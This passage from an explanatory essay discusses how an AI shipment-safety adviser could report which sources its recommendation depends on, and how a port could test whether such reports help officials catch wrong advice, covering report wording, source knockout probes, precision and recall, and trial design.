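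> I recommend holding the shipment, but without the laboratory report I would recommend releasing it. I recommended holding it in all 20 reruns with every source and in 4 of 20 without the laboratory report. The two news reports rely on the same informant. Without either news report, I still recommended holding in 17 of 20 reruns. I could not open the exporter's safety certificate, so the tests did not include it. The tests also do not show whether the laboratory is reliable.

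A worse report on the same tests would be:

> I recommend holding the shipment. I reached this conclusion after 100 sensitivity tests on three sources. The laboratory report was the most important and contributed 62% of the evidence.

Everything in the second report could be true, since 62% is the laboratory report's share of the total Shapley value. But the official can't tell from it that, without the laboratory report, the adviser would release the ship, because it gives the number of tests but not their results.

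The first report begins with the decisive source and the recommendation the AI would make without it. It includes the new recommendation because "my advice would change" could mean releasing the ship or only ordering another test. If the advice changes only when two sources are both missing, the report should name both. Rorseth and colleagues' if-then rules can shorten a long list of source combinations to a sentence such as "I would hold the shipment if I had either the laboratory report or both news reports."

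The official also needs to know whether each result came from a rerun, an estimate or the adviser's own prediction. "In reruns, I recommended release" describes what happened, while "I expect that I would recommend release" is a prediction that nobody has checked. For an estimate based on probabilities, the report should warn that the result may show only that the original wording became less likely. For reruns, it should give the counts, since the official should not treat 4 of 20 and 11 of 20 with the same caution. A tester who has calculated the break-even level of trust in the laboratory can add that too.

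Finally, the report should cover what nobody tested. If Rorseth and colleagues' tool RAGE reaches its search limit without finding a combination of sources that changes the answer, writing "no combination of sources changed the answer" would mislead an official unless the report also gave the limit.

### When to show it

A port could show a report with every recommendation, only when a source or group is decisive, or only when the official asks.

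Officials who were shown a report every time would see a lot of reassuring text, and the car buyers who saw reassuring agreement caught fewer of the adviser's errors. Officials may also stop reading the reports. *Safety Nudges* (2026), which describes a tool that warns chatbot users about risks as they type, cites evidence that people pay less and less attention to repeated security warnings. It recommends prioritizing the most consequential concerns, cutting redundant warnings and letting users control how often warnings appear.

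Providing source reports only on request wastes nobody's time, but the official has to know when to ask. The CIA division chief who had heard that Curveball might be a fabricator saw no reason to ask, because he assumed that the agencies had other evidence.

The best choice is probably to show decisive sources automatically and the other results on request. An official who distrusts the newspaper behind report C could then look up C and learn that removing it makes no difference. The official would get this reassurance when already in doubt. That fits a hypothesis Srinivasan and Thomason set out to test, that explanations supporting an AI's answer work better when people see them only when their trust is low.

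If nobody has run the tests, an official who sees no warning may wrongly conclude that no source is decisive. The screen should therefore show "not tested" in that case.

### Letting the official remove a source

A written report covers only the source removals that a tester thought of, but an official may have a doubt that nobody anticipated. *Human-AI Chain-of-Thought* (Conklin and North, 2026) proposes a control called the Knockout Probe, which lets the user exclude a cited source, have the model repeat the task and compare the answers.

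Conklin and North warn that excluded content can survive elsewhere in the conversation. Suppose the adviser wrote this morning that the laboratory had found 40 micrograms of toxin per kilogram. If the official excludes the laboratory report this afternoon, the adviser can still read that sentence. Summaries and other retrieved documents may repeat the figure too. They propose that the software show the user what it is about to keep, and mark any answers or summaries that depend on the excluded source so that the user can review or regenerate them.

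Some AI companies also return a model's reasoning in encrypted form, to be sent back with the next question. Nobody outside the company can remove the laboratory's result from that reasoning, so Conklin and North would then start again from material the user can control. They add that even if the model complies, an answer that never mentions the laboratory could still depend on its result.

Because the adviser's answers vary, Conklin and North also call for repeated runs and matched controls. At the port, a suitable control would be to remove a document of similar length that shouldn't matter, such as the crew list. If the advice changes as often without the crew list as it does without the laboratory's result, the cause may be the length or order of the documents rather than the result itself.

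Officials may also want to try several changes in a row. *PRAXA* (Gathani, Li and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 141 publications on what-if analysis and found that existing tools mostly support a single step, although users need several. An official who excludes the laboratory report and gets "release" might next want to add a second laboratory's result, or see what happens if the news reports are also wrong.

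An official who wants to release the ship can misuse this freedom by excluding sources until the adviser agrees. The port could discourage this by asking for a reason before each exclusion and logging every run, including those the official ignored.

Conklin and North's prototype lets people view and navigate a conversation, but excluding material is still a proposal. They plan to measure whether people accept wrong advice or reject right advice, and whether excluded content comes back, but they have no results from users yet.

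### Checking that the report is right

A port should check whether its reports are accurate before it tests whether they help anyone. Suppose a tester takes 100 past cases with five sources each, removes each source on its own, and finds that 40 of the 500 removals change the recommendation. The reports on those cases named 50 sources as decisive, but removing the source changed the recommendation for only 30 of them.

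| | Removal changes the recommendation | Removal doesn't change it |
|---|---|---|
| Report names the source | 30 | 20 |
| Report doesn't name it | 10 | 440 |

Precision is the share of named sources that are decisive, here 30 / 50 = 60%. Recall is the share of decisive sources that the reports named, 30 / 40 = 75%. Accuracy is the share of all 500 removals for which the reports were correct, (30 + 440) / 500 = 94%.

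High accuracy doesn't by itself show that an adviser can tell which sources matter. An adviser that always wrote "removing this source would change nothing" would be correct for 460 of the 500 removals, or 92%, because removing most sources wouldn't change the advice.

Low precision and low recall both cause problems for the official. At 60% precision, 20 of the 50 warnings are false alarms, and at 75% recall, the official gets no warning about 10 of the 40 decisive sources. A false alarm may lead to an unnecessary phone call, while a missed source could leave a contaminated shipment on the market, so a port may accept lower precision in return for higher recall. The port should also allow for chance, because with only 40 decisive sources in the test, the true recall could easily be anywhere from 60% to 86%.

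In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) give a real example of how accuracy misleads. They showed language models a description of a personal dispute along with the user's opinion about who was in the wrong. After a model agreed with the user, they asked it whether its answer would change if the opinion were removed. The answer would change in half of the test cases. The last column of the table applies each model's rates to the port's 500 removals, of which only 8% matter.

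| Model | Real changes it predicted | False alarms among non-changes | Accuracy in the balanced test | Accuracy if 8% of removals matter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 100% | 100% | 50% | 8% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, untrained | 0% | 0% | 50% | 92% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on such predictions | 82% | 9% | 86.5% | 90% |

Neither untrained model can distinguish decisive sources from the rest, since one always predicts a change and the other never does. The trained model can, and it would identify about 33 of the port's 40 decisive sources, but it would be less accurate overall than the model that never predicts a change. These rates come from removing a sentence of opinion, so they don't measure how well the models would predict the effect of removing a document.

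Karvonen and colleagues ran each model ten times with the opinion and ten times without it. They counted a difference of at least 50 percentage points as a change and a difference of up to 15 points as no change, and left out everything in between. This gives clean labels, but a port also has to cover the cases in between. If an adviser recommended holding in 90% of runs with the laboratory report and 55% without it, the result would be left out. If the share fell from 55% to 45%, the majority recommendation would reverse, but the rule would count it as no change. A port should label sources by whether the majority recommendation changes, keep a separate category for results too close to call, and publish how many fall into it.

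Karvonen and colleagues also found that models trained to predict their own behaviour did no better than different models trained on the same examples. Three tools that read a model's internal activity didn't help an outside predictor either. So the port could have a separate model draft its reports, and it shouldn't give a report extra credit for using such tools.

### A trial with four groups

An accurate report may still not help anyone. To find out, the port could assign people at random to four groups and have them judge the same past or invented shipments:

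- **Advice alone:** people see only the recommendation.
- **Citations:** people also see links to the sources.
- **Measured report:** people see the citations and an accurate report based on reruns.
- **Random report:** people see the citations and a report with the same layout and length, but it names a source picked at random.

| Comparison | What it isolates |
|---|---|
| Citations with advice alone | The effect of links to sources |
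| Measured report with citations | What the report adds to the display many advisers already have |
| Random report with citations | The effect of something that looks like a report |
| Measured report with random report | Whether it matters that the report names the right source |

If both reports help people catch more errors, and by the same amount, the measurements didn't cause the improvement. Seeing any warning may have made people more careful, and the port could provide one without 820 runs. If only the measured report helps, its content matters. With five sources, a name picked at random will be right about a fifth of the time, which slightly narrows the gap between the two reports. Picking only from sources that aren't decisive avoids this, but then some of the gap may come from harm done by false reports. Comparing each report with citations alone would show how much of the gap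 comes from that harm.

The choice of cases matters as much as the choice of groups. Officials may know something about a source that the adviser doesn't, so the trial has to give people such knowledge. Everyone could receive a short note about a source with each shipment, such as "The laboratory recently failed an inspection." In some cases the note should be about a decisive source that is wrong, so that the advice is wrong too. In others it should be about a source that doesn't affect the advice, because otherwise people could do well by rejecting the advice whenever a note looked bad. Some doubtful decisive sources should turn out to be right, as they sometimes do in real life. The trial also needs wrong recommendations that don't depend on any single source, because a reassuring report could do harm in those cases.

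### How many people the trial needs

The main result should be corrective override, which in the car experiment was about 42% among people who saw only the overall recommendation, with or without an explanation. Suppose the port wants to detect a rise to 52%. The usual formula for the number of wrong-advice decisions in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ is 0.42 and p₂ is 0.52. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false positive to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real rise of this size. The result is 7.84 × 0.4932 / 0.01, or about 387. If each person judges 16 shipments and the adviser is wrong about four of them, each group needs about 97 people, or 388 in total. Detecting a rise of only five points would take about four times as many.

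The formula treats all 387 decisions as independent, but each person makes four of them. The ported formula should therefore multiply n by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of wrong-advice decisions per person and ρ is the correlation between them. A correlation of 0.1 would raise the requirement to 503 decisions, or 126 people per group.

Differences between cases may matter more than differences between people. Mishra and colleagues found almost no variation between people beyond what chance would produce, but a lot between cars. The odds of a correct decision were about 2.5 times as high for a car one standard deviation easier than average. More participants wouldn't have made the results on errors much more precise, because the 64 listings contained only 16 mistakes. A port should collect dozens of different wrong recommendations and show each one equally often in every group.

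The trial also has to be able to detect harm. With 97 people each judging 12 right recommendations, it could reliably detect a fall in correct adherence of about five points from 70%, which may not be sensitive enough. If the adviser is right 75% of the time, a ten-point rise in corrective override means people catch 2.5 more errors per 100 shipments, but a five-point fall in correct adherence means they reject 3.75 more good recommendations.

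### Which decisions to count

Researchers don't agree on how to measure whether people rely on an AI appropriately. Raees and Papangelis sort the 22 experiments in their 2026 survey into three approaches. Ten use the "traditional view", which measures whether people follow right advice and reject wrong advice in their final decisions. Correct adherence and corrective override belong to this approach.

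Another ten experiments measure whether people changed their minds, counting only cases where either the person's first answer or the AI's was right, but not both. Relative AI reliance is the share of cases in which someone who was wrong at first switches to the AI's right answer. Relative self-reliance is the share in which someone who was right at first keeps that answer when the AI is wrong. The remaining two experiments study "dominance", or whether the AI's influence on people's decisions does good or harm.

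The choice of measure can change the result a lot. Suppose the adviser is wrong about 25 shipments. An official's first answer is right for 15 of them, and the official keeps that answer for nine. For the other ten, the official makes the same mistake as the adviser and doesn't correct it. Corrective override is 9 / 25 = 36%, while relative self-reliance is 9 / 15 = 60%.

Relative self-reliance better shows whether people hold on to a good judgment under pressure from an AI. But it leaves out anyone who at first agreed with the wrong advice, then read the report, called the laboratory and changed their mind. Such corrections are one of the main purposes of a source report, so corrective override is the better main measure for this trial. The port can still ask for a first answer and calculate relative self-reliance as well. The word "overreliance" also needs a definition, because the survey's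 appendix counts only people who abandon a right answer for the AI's wrong one, while others count everyone who ends up following wrong advice.

Raees and Papangelis found no consistent pattern in what works. Seven studies reported that their intervention improved appropriate reliance, five that it reduced it and six that it had no clear effect. Twenty of the 22 experiments also collected opinions, such as ratings of trust or confidence, but Raees and Papangelis warn that these don't show whether people relied on the AI appropriately. Their search covered only peer-reviewed work in two databases. In most of the experiments, participants chose from fixed answers, so the measures may suit a decision to hold or release a ship better than long written advice.

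### Experience, haste and habit

Twenty of the 22 experiments in the survey used laypeople or crowd workers, and in nearly half, the task had little to do with what the participants knew. Port officials may react differently. In one subgroup of the car experiment, people who knew more about cars were more likely to override the adviser. An experienced official may know which laboratories are careless and so learn more from a source report than a layperson would, or may already know enough not to need it. The port should run the trial with officials if it can. If each official judged 80 shipments, 20 of them with wrong advice, about 20 officials per group would provide the 387 decisions, before allowing for repeated measurements. If decisions by the same official had a correlation of 0.1, the number of decisions needed would nearly triple.

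Time pressure could erase a benefit found when people aren't rushed. Mishra and colleagues made participants look at each listing for at least 20 seconds, but an official with a queue of ships may glance at a report for two seconds. To test this, a port could give half of each group a realistic time limit and record whether people opened the report.

Habituation takes longer to study. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that AI agents had submitted to public software projects. The reviewers approved 30.5% of submissions in the first half of their reviews and 36.6% in the second. Among those with at least 20 reviews, the rate rose from 27.9% in the first tenth to 42.8% in the last. The reviewers may have grown careless, but the AI agents may also have improved, or the reviewers may have learned when to trust them. Four common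 measures of how varied, specific and constructive the reviewers' comments were showed no clear decline, so a port probably can't detect habituation by reading officials' notes. It could instead occasionally include test shipments with known errors and see how many the officials catch.

Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomized trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 dealt with changes in people's behaviour over time. They separate several effects that an ordinary trial would mix together. Suppose that, after three months, the port finds these rates:

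| Officials' experience with source reports | Corrective override |
|---|---|
| Never had them | 42% |
| Seeing one for the first time | 52% |
| Had them throughout | 45% |
| Had them until today, but not today | 38% |

The immediate effect is a gain of 10 points, from 42% to 52%. The habituation effect is a loss of 7, from 52% to 45%, so the overall benefit after three months is only 3 points. The skilling effect, as Wang and Baiocchi call it, is a loss of 4 points, from 42% to 38%. In this example, officials who had grown used to the reports became worse at catching errors without them.

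To measure all of these, Wang and Baiocchi would give some officials the reports throughout, give others none, and have the rest start or stop at staggered times. Many trials instead decide at random, case by case, whether the same person gets help. That can bias the results, because an official used to reports may behave differently even on cases without one. The staggered design needs more officials to be equally precise, so several ports might have to run it together. It also assumes that the adviser stays the same throughout. If a supplier replaced the model halfway through, the port couldn't tell whether the officials had changed or the advice had.
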